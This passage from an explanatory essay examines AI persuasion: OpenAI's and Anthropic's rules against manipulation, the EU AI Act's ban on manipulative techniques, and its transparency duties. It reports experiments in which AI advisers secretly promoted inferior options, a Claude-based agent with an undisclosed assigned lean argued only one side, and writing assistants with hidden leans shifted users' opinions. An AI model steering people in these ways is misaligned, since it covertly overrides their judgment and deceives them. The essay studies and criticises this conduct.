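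OpenAI nearly adopts the standard of reflection but limits it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," because that would replace the person's judgment with the model's. A model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, for example before she sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made."

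In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation," or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left these prohibitions unchanged.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion.

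Rules like these address lying, pressure and flattery, but they can miss one-sided argument. In Anthropic's own trial, the agent was a version of Claude instructed to stay honest, and its influence came from "making the case for only one option," as Herdağdelen and colleagues put it. An honest lawyer does the same, but the client knows whose side the lawyer is on. The constitution's disclosure test would arguably apply here, since the participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a lean. It is less clear whether any rule against manipulation covers an agent that has no assigned lean but suggests the same options to nearly everyone.

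It is also uncertain how closely models follow these documents. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which are common in political persuasion. A charity that asks a chatbot for its best argument for donating is making a legitimate request, but a campaign that sends the same argument to a million voters might violate the ban on "scaled" manipulation, or might be doing ordinary campaigning.

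Outside researchers could check whether a company follows its rules by measuring opinions, as Hewitt and colleagues did, instead of reading the rules. Even if the company complied perfectly, its rules wouldn't bind people who run someone else's downloadable model and may have made it more persuasive.

### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

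Few of the influences in these experiments would clearly meet all the conditions. The best candidates are the advisers that secretly promoted an inferior option in the study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, because they had a hidden aim and changed what people preferred. Steering someone to a worse fitness tracker is hardly significant harm, but the same tactic could cause such harm if it led someone to take out a ruinous loan.

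Opinion shifts fit the ban less well. The writing assistants had a hidden lean that most users didn't notice. But a mother who becomes half a point more favorable to banning TikTok has not obviously made a decision, and it would be hard to argue that her new opinion harms anybody. A court would also need evidence that she would have decided differently without the assistant. Experiments with control groups can provide that evidence for groups, but not for one person. The made-up film facts would probably fall outside the ban too, since getting a turtle's color wrong isn't a purposefully deceptive technique.

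The requirement of harm is justified because without it the ban might cover advertising, election campaigns and a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking. But a small shift across a whole electorate could matter a great deal even if no single voter suffers significant harm, and a test for harm in individual decisions is badly suited to detecting such a shift.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act apply much more widely. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot that poses as a voter would break these rules. The mother's email to the school board would probably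 carry no visible notice, because it is a private letter that she is writing with some help.

These duties help people who want to know what they are reading, which may be reason enough to have them, but they look weak as a limit on persuasion. In the experiment that used the European Union's own label, the labeled chatbot persuaded people about as much as the unlabeled one. The label also shows only where the text came from, and readers may have more use for knowing which side the system was told to favor. A rule could require companies and campaigns to disclose any such instruction. Judging by the results of warning writers, disclosure might do little for readers, but it would at least give journalists and political opponents something to check.
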